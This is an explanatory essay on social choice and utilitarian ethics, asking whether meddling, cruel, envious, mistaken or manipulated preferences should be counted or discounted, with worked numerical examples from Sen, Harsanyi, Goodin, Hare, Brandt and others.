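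The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome we choose, another ranks above it, either because the decision was one person's to make or because both people prefer it.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved the general result. If a rule ranks outcomes without cycles, whatever people prefer, and lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes, it cannot also satisfy the Pareto principle, even in a weak version that applies only when everyone prefers the change.

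The book covers the case where the two pairs share an outcome. Suppose instead that they share none, with Ann deciding between a and b and Bob between c and d. Ann's order, from best to worst, is d, a, b, c, and Bob's is b, c, d, a. Ann's choice puts a above b, both of them put b above c, Bob's choice puts c above d, and both of them put d above a, so the ranking is again a circle. If Ann and Bob both had the right to decide between the same two outcomes, their rights would conflict whenever they disagreed.

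### Discounting meddling preferences

We can escape the circle by counting only what each reader wants for himself. For s, suppose that reading the book is worth 2 to Lewd and −2 to Prude, which fits the two orderings, and that what one man reads does not affect the other's life.

| Outcome | Lewd's s | Prude's s | Sum of s | Lewd's U | Prude's U | Sum of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 0 | −2 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
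| Lewd reads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| No one reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of s's ranks "Lewd reads" first, "no one reads" second and "Prude reads" last, which agrees with both private decisions. This ranking violates the Pareto principle for total utilities, since both men would prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd. But moving the book from Lewd to Prude would make each man's own life worse by 2.

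This depends on leaving out Prude's distress. If knowing that Lewd is reading makes Prude suffer, that suffering counts as part of Prude's own welfare under Ng's rule. Suppose the distress lowers Prude's s by 3 units. "Lewd reads" then has a total of −1 and ranks below "no one reads", which goes against Lewd's choice about his own reading. To protect Lewd, we have to discount some real suffering. Williams suggested ignoring pains that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

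Discounting can also interfere with a private decision. Suppose that Lewd would enjoy the book but decides not to read it, to spare his mother's feelings. The sum of s's may still be higher if he reads it, because it excludes his reason for refusing. A sum of personal preferences therefore cannot replace a right to decide.

### Limiting the Pareto principle

Sen instead took the paradox to show that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. He admitted that it is hard for a community to reject what all its members prefer, but he thought that people's reasons for a preference can matter as well as the preference itself. If Lewd and Prude both wanted Prude to have the book because he had an exam on Lawrence, their agreement would settle the question. It carries less weight when Lewd wants to corrupt Prude and Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd.

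The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object that anyone who departs from the Pareto principle must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off. In this example, that is true only if welfare is measured by total utility, since following the principle makes both men worse off if welfare is measured by s.

A milder limit applies the Pareto principle to the choice of rules instead of to every outcome. Lewd and Prude might both prefer a general rule that lets people choose their own reading, since either could be the next target of someone's disapproval. They would then accept the rule's results even in a case where both would like an exception. But if they expect no other cases, they may both prefer a rule that makes the exception.

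### Letting people trade their rights

Lewd and Prude could also make the exception themselves. Lewd could promise not to read the book if Prude promises to read it, and both would prefer that outcome to Lewd reading it. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden lists several critics, including himself, who argue that Sen mischaracterised liberty. A right to decide what to read can be understood as a power to act, which its holder may use, waive or bargain with. On this view, the right doesn't require society's ranking of outcomes to follow the holder's preferences.

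The bargain is hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude has a reason to break his promise to read it, because he would rather not. If Lewd expects this, he will keep the book. To enforce the bargain, someone would have to check that Prude reads the book, a task that does not suit a liberal state.

Chang builds his theory of social welfare on rights that people can waive. He agrees with Dworkin that objectionable external preferences should not count as benefits when people's interests conflict. But he would give the Pareto principle priority over this and other principles of fairness, so these principles would apply only when someone wants to invoke them, and a right could be set aside if everyone, including its holder, preferred that.

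A simple version of this idea does not work as a ranking. If we compare outcomes two at a time, using the Pareto principle when both men agree and their s's when they don't, Sen's circle returns. To avoid it, we have to let the ranking of two outcomes depend on a third. If Lewd could not read the book anyway, Prude would have nothing to gain from a bargain, and "no one reads" should rank above "Prude reads". If Lewd can read it, the bargain becomes possible and "Prude reads" ranks higher. Many social choice theorists do not allow this kind of dependence. Chang says his own measures rank all outcomes without circles but violate some standard conditions. He argues that those conditions are too strict because they rule out rights that people can give up.

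Chang's approach also seems to permit some trades that liberals may dislike. The intolerant majority's disgust would not count as a reason to expel the minority, but the majority could offer the minority money to leave. If everyone in the minority accepted, everyone would prefer the result, so it would count as an improvement under Chang's theory. This is much better than expulsion, because any member of the minority can refuse. But poor people may find it hard to refuse, and the majority's prejudice would then still determine where they live.

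## Do cruel and envious preferences count?

Prude wanted to control what Lewd read without making him suffer, but some people do want others to suffer. Suppose a crowd gathers to watch an official flog a man. The man would lose 100 units of utility, and each onlooker would gain 1. With 50 onlookers, the flogging lowers total utility by 50. With 100 it leaves the total unchanged, and with 150 it raises the total by 50.

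Counting only self-regarding utility, s, excludes the onlookers' bare wish that the man suffer, but any pleasure they take in the flogging still counts because it is part of how well their own lives go. The total can therefore still favor the flogging. Anyone who wants to protect the man has to leave out some real pleasure, forbid the flogging whatever the total, or accept the total and find some other reason to discourage cruelty.

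### Goodwill as a reason to exclude malice

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even those a person would keep after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. He held that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill to one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". This view excludes the onlookers' pleasure in the flogging and their wish for it, while still counting their hunger and headaches as much as anyone's.

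Goodwill alone does not justify this exclusion. Suppose a dam would flood one farmer's field and benefit another farmer far more. A utilitarian would build it, so goodwill to one person can justify harming another if the gain is large enough. Harsanyi therefore needs a reason to treat the gain from malice differently from the gain from the dam. Adding up utilities does not provide one, because a unit of satisfaction adds the same amount whatever produced it.

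His argument is better understood as applying before preferences are added up. At the end of the essay, he says that rational argument can show people only how to act if they want an impartially sympathetic observer to approve. If sympathy is why preferences count, it may also limit which ones count. But such an observer would presumably have some sympathy for the onlookers too, and be a little sorry to see them bored. To give their pleasure no weight, the observer has to disapprove of it, which requires a moral judgement about motives as well as sympathy.

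Harsanyi cites the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart for the contrary view. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people exist and are being tormented, and delights in it. He thought this better than a universe whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and is miserable about it. Suppose, similarly, that the flogging is a trick in which the victim is an actor who feels nothing, and 150 people go home happy. Smart would count their pleasure, and Harsanyi would not. If the trick seems harmless, that suggests the main thing wrong with a cruel pleasure is the harm to the victim.

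Excluding malice can conflict with the Pareto principle for total utilities, just as counting only s can. Suppose two enemies each care twice as much about hurting the other as about avoiding harm to themselves, so that U₁ = s₁ − 2s₂ and U₂ = s₂ − 2s₁. A duel that lowers both s₁ and s₂ by 1 raises each enemy's total utility by −1 + 2 = 1, so both want to fight. If malice is excluded, the duel is a loss of 1 for each. Most people could probably accept that the duel makes things worse, but they would then be applying the Pareto principle to corrected preferences, not actual ones.

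It can be hard to tell which preferences are malicious. A nurse may resent a colleague who gets more pay for the same work, and a mother may want her son's killer to go to prison. Harsanyi notes that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson drew a broader distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but says Nelson gave no clear criterion for it.

Harsanyi returned to the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). His wider rule of 1995 excludes kind preferences as well as malevolent ones, so we don't have to judge motives. But an onlooker can still claim that he only wants an exciting evening for himself.

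Neither rule protects someone harmed by a crowd that bears him no ill will. Suppose 150 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from an open-air concert, but the noise would give a sick man nearby a migraine that lowers his welfare by 100. Nobody wishes him ill, so all the pleasure counts under both rules and the total again rises by 50. Someone who objects to the concert as strongly as to the flogging should blame the practice of adding up many small gains rather than the crowd's motives. But the flogging seems worse, so motives probably matter too.

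### Goodin's laundering of preferences

In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political philosopher Goodin (1995) distinguishes two ways to protect people from cruel majorities. An output filter, such as a right not to be flogged, rules out certain decisions however much utility they would produce. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. Laundering preferences, which means removing or correcting some of them before adding them up, is an input filter.

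The two filters can lead to different decisions. Suppose a council can house some refugees in either a dry building or a damp one, and both are lawful and cost the same. The dry building is worth 60 units more to the refugees, but hostile residents would gain 80 from seeing them in the damp one. Both buildings satisfy the refugees' right to housing, so a council that only protects rights chooses the damp one, by 80 to 60. It would choose the dry one if it left out the residents' hostility.

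Goodin also thinks that officials show people disrespect by giving any weight to a wish to degrade them, even if other preferences outweigh it. He would therefore object to counting the pleasure of the 50 onlookers, even though the total is already against them. He accepts output filters as a backup, and the case of the man with the migraine seems to need one, because it involves no malice to launder.

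Goodin argues that much laundering can be justified by people's own preferences, or by the reasons for counting them, rather than by a view of what people ought to want. One of his five grounds is that people's choices may not reflect what they really want, for example because they lack information. But this gives little reason to launder the preferences of onlookers who know exactly what a flogging is like.

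He also suggests that people may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. Suppose 151 people are equally likely to be the man who gets flogged. Each has a 1 in 151 chance of losing 100 and otherwise gains 1, so each expects to gain about 0.33, and they would agree to allow the flogging. If there were only 81 people, each would expect to lose about 0.25, and they would agree to ban it. Agreement between people at equal risk therefore protects the victim only when the sum of gains and losses already does. If the victims always come from the same minority, everyone else has even less reason to agree to a ban. Goodin accepts that the majority's tolerance must then come from moral principle.

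Another reason to discount cruel preferences is that people have preferences about their own preferences. If 60 of the 150 onlookers are ashamed of enjoying floggings and wish they did not, we can respect that wish by leaving out their enjoyment. The remaining 90 units are not enough to outweigh the man's loss. But this gives no reason to discount the enjoyment of onlookers who are proud of their tastes.

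Goodin argues that even a proud sadist may have an implicit preference against getting his way. According to Goodin, a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity, so a public policy that treated people like dogs would spoil his pleasure. But the sadist needs only a general recognition of human dignity, and can want an exception made for a particular victim. The argument also does not apply to someone who hates a group and wants its members gone.

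For his last ground, Goodin quotes Harsanyi's argument that sympathy could hardly require us to help sadists cause unnecessary suffering, however many of them would enjoy it. This covers a proud crowd of any size, but it relies on calling the suffering "unnecessary". The suffering is necessary for the crowd's pleasure, so we can call it unnecessary only if we have already decided that this pleasure is not a reason to cause it. Goodin admits that people's own preferences may not justify as much laundering as we want, and that we may then have to appeal to ideals that do not depend on what anyone wants.

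People also launder their own preferences in public. Goodin cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that villagers gave more weight to the good of the community during discussions than they had beforehand. He thinks voters behave similarly. A single vote almost never decides an election, so it does little for the voter's private interests, but it lets the voter take a moral stand. Laundering of this kind won't filter out cruel preferences that people hold on principle.

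For these cases he proposes that legislatures extend their rules of courtesy. Members of the United States Congress may not speak disparagingly of any state, for example, and a similar rule could forbid members to insult groups of citizens. Members could still vote as their constituents wished, so the refugees might still get the damp building. Goodin concedes that the rule might be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks it would help to protect people's self-respect.

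### Hare's case for counting cruelty in full

R. M. Hare thought we should count every preference in proportion to its strength, including a sadist's. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people should rely on simple rules and firm dispositions, such as a horror of cruelty. In critical thinking, which is slower and more careful, they should choose those rules and dispositions by weighing everyone's preferences impartially.

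The blog post *External Preferences* (2009) quotes a 1992 passage in which Hare imagines a wise educator who aims to satisfy all preferences "indiscriminately, weight for weight". The educator would encourage desires compatible with other people's and discourage those that defeat them. Suppose 150 children could grow up to enjoy either floggings or football, gaining 1 unit each from either. A flogging yields 150 − 100 = 50 after subtracting the victim's loss, and a football match yields 150. The educator has counted the taste for cruelty at full weight and still has a reason to discourage it, without first deciding which motives are wicked. This also explains why the trick with the actor seems less bad than a real flogging.

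But this reasoning is about which tastes people should acquire. If the crowd already enjoys floggings and can't learn to like football, the total is 50 higher with the flogging. Hare can reply that well-brought-up people would refuse to allow the flogging, and that it is good to have such people because those who made exceptions would make many mistakes. This does protect the man, but it implies that their refusal made the outcome worse in this case, and people who see nothing to regret in the refusal will reject that.

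Hare gave an argument for counting cruel preferences. He thought that a moral judgement about one situation must apply to every situation exactly like it, including those in which I have someone else's place and desires. He also claimed that if I fully understand what I would want in that place, I come to have an equally strong preference now about what should happen to me there. A conflict between people thus becomes a conflict among my own preferences, which I can settle by balancing them.

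Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, uses sadism to question this. I may know that if I were a sadist I would want to cause pain, without now wanting my sadistic self to cause it. If he is right, I can imagine being one of the onlookers and still give their pleasure no weight.

A fanatic can use the same objection. A Nazi can admit that he would want to live if he were Jewish, yet still want now to be killed in that case. If people may disregard preferences they think corrupt, the Nazi can ignore his victims' wish to live just as a decent judge can ignore the crowd's cruel preferences. Hare's argument doesn't allow either of them to do this, because it gives every preference its full weight. He therefore had to rely on the claim that no real Nazi's desires were strong enough to prevail, which doesn't help when 150 weak desires are added together.

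Rabinowicz examines a gap in Hare's argument that affects this step. He imagines a teacher who would rather cycle to his office than drive, with a preference of strength 4. Two students waiting for him want him to drive so that he arrives sooner. Their preferences have strengths 3 and 2, which add up to 5, so a utilitarian would tell him to drive. But when the teacher imagines being each student, he acquires preferences about two imaginary situations. These do not conflict with his preference about the actual situation, so he does not yet have to weigh them against it.

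As Rabinowicz reads him, Hare tries to connect the situations by extending a preference from one to the others and checking whether it persists there. But this method weighs the teacher's preference against only one opposing preference at a time. His preference outweighs the first student's by 4 to 3 and the second's by 4 to 2, so the method implies that the teacher should cycle.

If we judged the flogging in this way, the victim's preference of 100 would outweigh each onlooker's preference of 1, however large the crowd. But the method makes the strongest single preference decisive, so a fanatic with a desire of strength 101 could override any number of victims who would each lose 100. The philosopher Ingmar Persson proposed that the judge instead pretend, as in Harsanyi's second argument, to have an equal chance of being in any position. This restores the utilitarian total, and so favours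 the flogging when there are 150 onlookers. Hare wanted moral reasoning to work without pretence, so he did not adopt the proposal.

### An agent who wants the opposite

A single agent with purely hostile preferences can also cause problems. If a contrarian's utility falls by 1 whenever Ann's rises by 1, and rises by 1 whenever hers falls by 1, then nothing that benefits Ann can be a Pareto improvement, even if everyone else wants it. If the contrarian's utility has the same weight in the sum as Ann's, the two cancel out, and Ann's preferences have no effect on the group's decisions.

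A more ambitious contrarian opposes everyone. Let T be the total of the other people's utilities, and let the contrarian's utility be −T. If we give it a weight of k, the new total is

T − kT = (1 − k)T

When k is below 1, this ranks outcomes as T does, so the contrarian makes no difference. When k is 1, all outcomes tie, and when k is above 1, the ranking is reversed. Harsanyi's theorem allows k to be 0.01 but not zero. To set k to zero, we have to weaken the Pareto principle to require only that two options be equally good when everyone is indifferent between them. The weights can then be positive, zero or negative.

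Harsanyi's argument for giving the contrarian zero weight is that we can leave out its hostility and still count anything it wants for its own life. If it wants nothing for its own life, it has no preferences left to count. This is a better argument than the claim that people who form a group for mutual benefit have no reason to admit someone who gains only when they lose. They may also have no reason to admit people who can offer them nothing, such as the severely disabled, so this is a poor test of whose preferences matter.

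A negative weight is harder to justify. If we give the contrarian who opposes Ann a weight of −1, the sum counts her utility twice, so Ann gets extra weight because someone hates her. If the contrarian also gets hungry and we apply the negative weight to its whole utility function, we have a reason to starve it.

We could apply the negative weight only to malicious pleasure, on the grounds that such pleasure is bad in itself. The flogging then lowers the total by 250 instead of 100. But the trick with the actor also lowers it by 150, so it would be worth imposing a loss of 149 on an innocent person to prevent a show that harms nobody. Giving malicious pleasure zero weight is enough to stop it from counting in favour of a flogging.

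### Envy and relative status

Harsanyi's list also included envy, which, unlike sadism, usually hurts the person who feels it. Suppose Bob buys a car that is worth 5 units of welfare to him, and each of his 20 neighbours loses 0.3 units through envy. The purchase lowers total welfare by 1 if we count the envy and raises it by 5 if we do not.

Economists disagree about whether losses from envy should count. According to Sen and Williams, James Mirrlees was willing to ignore some of the effects that people have on one another, such as unhappiness about what someone else reads, when the unhappy person could simply decide not to mind. The neighbours' loss could be ignored for the same reason if they could decide to stop being envious, but few people can. Richard Layard and Robert Frank treat losses of relative status more like pollution, as a harm that one person's income or spending does to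 others, and they see this as a reason for taxation. In 1978, Michael Boskin and Eytan Sheshinski showed that the case for redistributive taxes is stronger if people's welfare depends on their relative income.

Losing relative position can harm people who feel no envy. If other applicants start wearing expensive suits to interviews, Ann may need one to have the same chance of a job. If her neighbours become richer, she may have to pay more for a house near a good school. These losses would be just as large if she wished everyone well, so an argument for excluding envy is not a reason to ignore them.

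Even when people want status for its own sake, counting that preference may not change the total. Suppose two colleagues can each work an extra hour, which lowers their welfare by 1 unit after allowing for the pay. Whoever works longer gains 2 units from being ahead, and the other loses 2 from being behind. Each does better by working the extra hour, whatever the other does. But if both do, neither gets ahead and both are 1 unit worse off, so a limit on working hours would help them both. Goodin notes that people who see that pursuing status is self-defeating may agree to leave such preferences out. In this case the total falls by 2 whether or not we count them, because the gains and losses of status cancel out. Counting them would change the total only if the loss from being behind were larger or smaller than the gain from being ahead. Even a planner who gives status no weight has to consider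 it when predicting what people will do.

Harsanyi's argument from goodwill also seems weaker for envy than for sadism. An employer can announce a bonus or pay it privately. If the recipient doesn't care which, and an announcement would upset her envious colleagues, paying it privately spares them some pain without making anyone worse off. On a measure that gives envy no weight, the two options are equally good. Goodwill to the colleagues is a reason to prefer the private payment, even if it is not a reason to deny her the bonus.

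The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses sadism and envy in *Human Compatible* (2019), because he wants AI systems to act on human preferences and therefore has to ask which ones they should serve. He accepts Harsanyi's argument about sadism and thinks that designers could reasonably, if cautiously, have their systems ignore it. But he points out that envy and pride have much the same mathematical effect as sadism and are far more common. Suppose Ann cares about Bob with weight a, suffers from envy in proportion to how far he is ahead of her, with weight e, and takes pride in how far she is ahead of him, with weight p. Then

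U₁ = s₁ + as₂ − e(s₂ − s₁) + p(s₁ − s₂) = (1 + e + p)s₁ + (a − e − p)s₂

If a is 0.5, e is 0.4 and p is 0.3, Ann's utility is 1.7s₁ − 0.2s₂, so although she is fond of Bob, she prefers that his life go slightly worse.

We could correct this by replacing the negative number with zero, which leaves 1.7s₁. If Bob cares only about himself, the total is then 1.7s₁ + s₂, and Ann's life counts for more than his because she is envious and proud. If we instead remove her envy and pride, her utility becomes s₁ + 0.5s₂, and the total is s₁ + 1.5s₂. To know which correction is right, we would need to know why she wants Bob to do worse. We can't learn this from her choices, because someone with no affection for him and a little malice could have exactly the same preferences.

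## Should preferences caused by error, compulsion or manipulation be discounted?

Some preferences that are neither cruel nor meddlesome still seem to deserve less weight because of how the person came to have them. A preference may rest on a false belief, fade on reflection, or come from an illegitimate process such as manipulation. These grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same preference. Suppose Ann refuses to eat mushrooms, and there are three possible explanations.

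| Why Ann refuses mushrooms | Rests on a false belief | Would fade on reflection | Comes from an illegitimate process |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the ones in the shop are poisonous, but they are safe | yes | yes | no |
| They disgust her because she once fell ill after eating some, though she knows that flu was to blame | no | yes | no |
| They disgust her because her brother used to drug her mushrooms so that he could have her share, and nothing will shift the disgust | no | no | yes |

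In the first case, a host who put mushrooms in her soup wouldn't physically harm her. In the third, the soup would make her retch, however badly her brother behaved. So a preference's bad history doesn't show that we may ignore it while the person still has it.

### Informed preferences

Harsanyi thought that ethics and welfare economics should use informed preferences, which are the preferences people would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly thinks it works best. Drug A is the best treatment and B would do little for him, so Ron's informed preference is for A.

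Correcting this mistake does not change what Ron ultimately wants. Suppose recovery has a utility of 1 for him and continued illness a utility of 0. He thinks B has a 90 per cent chance of curing him and A a 50 per cent chance, so he expects a utility of 0.9 from B and 0.5 from A. If the true chances are 10 per cent for B and 90 per cent for A, he should expect 0.1 from B and 0.9 from A, with the utilities of recovery and illness unchanged. Someone adding up utilities can therefore give full weight to Ron's wish to recover while using the true probabilities.

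Addiction is a harder case because an addict may already know the facts. Harsanyi holds that an addict's true interests depend on the addict's own considered judgement. If a heavy smoker decides after careful thought to give up, that is his informed preference, even if he seldom resists the next cigarette. His desire to smoke may feel stronger, and he may act on it, but neither fact shows which desire he would rather satisfy. Harsanyi takes a smoker's request for medical help as evidence that the smoker really wants to stop.

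The same rule can favour taking the drug. Most dying patients in severe pain would probably choose to keep taking an addictive painkiller, and Harsanyi would accept their choice. He would also accept Freud's choice to refuse strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment. The rule is less helpful when an addict's considered judgement keeps changing, for example if he resolves to stop after each dose and changes his mind during each withdrawal.

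### Spurious preferences

Harsanyi also excluded what he called spurious preferences, which he did not regard as real preferences. One kind comes from compulsion, as when someone with a neurosis washes his hands dozens of times a day. Another comes from self-deception, as when people talk themselves into a fashionable taste and may end up not knowing what they really like.

Ng doubts that we can dismiss these preferences so easily. He finds it debatable whether devotees of obscure art are deceiving themselves. He points out that curing the hand-washer would be good, but turning off his water would be bad because it would distress him. Ng concludes that happiness is what matters, since the same preference seems to deserve respect in one case and not in the other.

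Someone who counts preferences can also explain why curing a compulsive hand-washer is better for him than turning off his water. He wants to be rid of the urge and, for as long as he has it, to avoid the distress of resisting it. A cure satisfies both wishes, while turning off the water leaves the urge in place and adds the distress. Excluding his preference to wash altogether would miss this difference.

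### Is there an error-free chooser inside each person?

To correct a preference, we need to know what the person would have wanted without the error, and sometimes there may be no answer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. If a mug costs $5 to make, giving someone a mug has a net benefit of $2.12 on the sellers' valuation and a net loss of $1.88 on the choosers'.

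Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent preferences as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what people would choose if they had full information and attention, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a faulty psychology distorts the choices of an error-free agent inside each person. Psychologists have not explained how such an agent would form its preferences, or why those preferences would be consistent.

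They illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit his cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not determine which is better overall, in which case he would make no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. If so, removing Joe's errors does not reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

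The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues also criticise, replied that we can often identify a corrected preference without assuming an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health and regrets every sugar binge, we have good evidence that she would prefer fruit if she were fully rational. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

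Their criticism is strongest when nothing else the person wants settles the question. It does not apply to Ron, who wants to recover but is wrong about which drug will help. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for the same energy supply. For the mug, an analyst can take a more modest approach proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which respects a preference between two options when irrelevant circumstances do not affect it and otherwise leaves the ambiguity unresolved. If one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, we could say that she prefers it to $2 and prefers $10 to it, but not whether she prefers it to $5.

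### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt asked instead how a real person's desires would respond to a treatment that he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. The treatment excludes rewards, punishments, evaluative language and the influence of anyone's prestige, because these could bring in other people's values. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive the treatment and irrational otherwise.

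In the second mushroom case, whenever the thought of mushrooms disgusted Ann, she would remind herself that flu had made her ill. If the disgust would then fade, it is irrational, even though she has no false beliefs about mushrooms.

Brandt described four kinds of faulty origin that make a desire or aversion likely to fail:

- It depends on a false belief, as Ron's preference for drug B does.
- The person took it over from parents or the surrounding culture without experience of the thing itself, like a boy who despises manual work because his parents sneered at it.
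- It generalises from an untypical case, such as one vicious dog.
- Early deprivation exaggerated it, as when someone who grew up poor cannot bear to spend money.

Harsanyi gives an example much like the dog, in which someone resents a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher.

The test may remove harmless desires. Someone may like Christmas carols only because she first heard them when she was about to get presents. If she kept reminding herself that the singing did not bring the presents, she might like carols less. Almost any learned liking could be vulnerable, including affection for one's mother. In a passage quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repeated reminders would actually diminish it. The book objects that this is no restriction, because what "would" happen under an imaginary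 treatment is still hypothetical.

This objection seems too quick, because it can be true that a sugar lump would dissolve in tea even if nobody ever drops it in. But Brandt's answer still does not solve the original problem. If the reminders would spoil the carols for her, that seems a reason to avoid the reminders, not to give her enjoyment less weight.

The test may also keep harmful desires. Sennett describes an alcoholic who knows he has lost his family, job and friends but cannot stop drinking. If his craving would survive any number of vivid reminders, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted that some desires learned firmly in childhood would pass for this reason. Harsanyi's rule gives a different result if the man has decided that he wants to stop, because it relies on his considered judgement, not on how persistent his craving is.

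Sennett suggests a third category. A desire would be irrational if the treatment weakened it, rational if the treatment created or strengthened it, and neither if the treatment had no effect. This avoids calling the craving rational, but it does not determine how much weight the craving should get. A love of music might also be unaffected by any facts, and few people would want to discount it.

Peter Railton's theory, which Loeb (1995) groups with Brandt's, is based on what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. It handles the cases of the drinker and the mushrooms better. The drinker's informed self could want him to lose the craving, even if no information would remove it. Ann's informed self could feel no disgust and still want her to avoid mushrooms tonight, knowing that they would make her retch. But the theory relies on the informed self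 having definite wishes, which the case of SuperReasoner gives some reason to doubt.

### Evolved drives

Ng argues that anyone who excludes spurious preferences should also discount some inherited tendencies. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce. This usually makes them happier too, since eating when hungry is pleasant and injury is painful, but a tendency can help animals reproduce without making them happier.

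One of Ng's examples is neglect of the future. While surveying people about their savings, he met a healthy young man who said he would save nothing even at annual interest rates of several hundred per cent. The man changed his answer only when Ng asked whether he would save if each dollar became a million dollars the next year. Ng suggests that foresight is poorly developed in many people because most other species manage almost entirely without it.

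Ng's other example is sexual risk. Suppose a man would gain 10 units of welfare from an encounter that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an infection that would reduce his welfare by 20,000 units. The expected loss from infection is 20 units, so he expects to end up 10 units worse off. He knows this, agrees that he should maximise his expected welfare, and goes ahead anyway. He has all the facts, so it is unclear whether Harsanyi's definition excludes his preference. Ng would discount it because what matters to us is how we feel, not how many copies of our genes survive.

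An evolutionary origin cannot be enough to justify discounting a preference, because parents' love for their children has one too. Ng's objection is to the loss of welfare. The man in the example accepts welfare as the standard, so he would reject his own choice on reflection. But a woman might want children even though she knows that having them would make her less happy. Ng would have to discount her wish unless the children's happiness made up for her loss, whereas Harsanyi would count it if she had thought it through.

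Ng also imagines a woman who finds a box in her office containing a photograph of a brutal attack on her mother. Even after learning what the photograph shows, she can't resist opening the box, though the sight would disturb her badly. Ng thinks a colleague would be right to take the box away, and says he would be grateful in her place. If she too were grateful, that would show that she preferred on reflection not to look. If she still insisted after careful thought that she wanted to know what had happened, taking the box would be much harder to justify.

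### Wants that production creates

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers use advertising and salesmanship to create many of the wants they then satisfy. He concluded that such wants cannot be urgent, so satisfying more of them is a poor reason to increase production. In the chapter "The Dependence Effect", he imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Galbraith says we would have every reason to help the man find these goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether to get rid of the demons instead of acquiring more goods.

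In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek replied that the conclusion does not follow. He agreed that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them. But he thought that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn almost all their other wants from others. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy books. He argued that if learned wants were unimportant, all of culture would be too.

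Hayek also distinguished influencing wants from determining them. Each producer tries to persuade consumers, but so do its rivals, and consumers also learn from their neighbours. Consumers can still choose between the competing offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusion would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people wanted.

Hayek is right that a learned want can be important, which defeats the general argument. But his concession leaves room for a narrower argument, because competition does not always protect people. A cult that controls what its members read and whom they meet has far more power over their wants than a soap manufacturer has. Hayek also does not answer the question Galbraith raises with his demons, whether someone gains anything when another person creates a want in him and then satisfies it.

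### Would the person reject how the desire arose?

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995) compares two people who have the urge to bark at anyone wearing a necktie. A psychologist kidnapped Jack and conditioned him to feel it. Jill lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and barking is the polite way to greet them, and she wants to show respect. Other people are responsible for both urges, but only Jill's seems to be her own.

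In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman tried to explain such differences by how a desire developed. He proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she did not resist its development when she considered it, or would not have resisted had she considered it. The process must not have impaired her ability to reflect, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

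Jack's urge fails Christman's condition because he would have resisted the conditioning if he could. Jill's manners meet it because she can think about how she learned them from her culture without objecting. The condition also helps to separate Hayek's examples from Galbraith's. A reader who finds out that a teacher worked hard to give her a taste for novels will probably be grateful, while a man who finds out that an advertiser exploited his loneliness to sell him a car may feel cheated.

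Indoctrination is a problem for Christman's condition. If a cult raises a child to believe that strict indoctrination is the best upbringing, she may approve of everything the cult did to her. Christman can reply that the upbringing damaged her ability to reflect, but he then needs a standard for healthy reflection that does not depend on her approval. A normal upbringing also shapes the values by which people judge it.

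People can also reject how a desire arose but keep the desire. Suppose the psychologist had instead conditioned Jack to love opera. Jack may hate what the psychologist did and still greatly enjoy going to the opera every week. His love of opera fails Christman's condition, but refusing him a ticket for that reason would only add to the harm.

### What a discount needs besides a cause

Ann's disgust, Jack's urge, Hayek's taste for Jane Austen and the wish to avoid pain all have causes. If having a cause outside a person's control were enough to discredit a preference, we would have to discount every preference. Anyone who discounts a preference therefore has to identify something unusual about its cause and explain why that undermines our reason for counting preferences.

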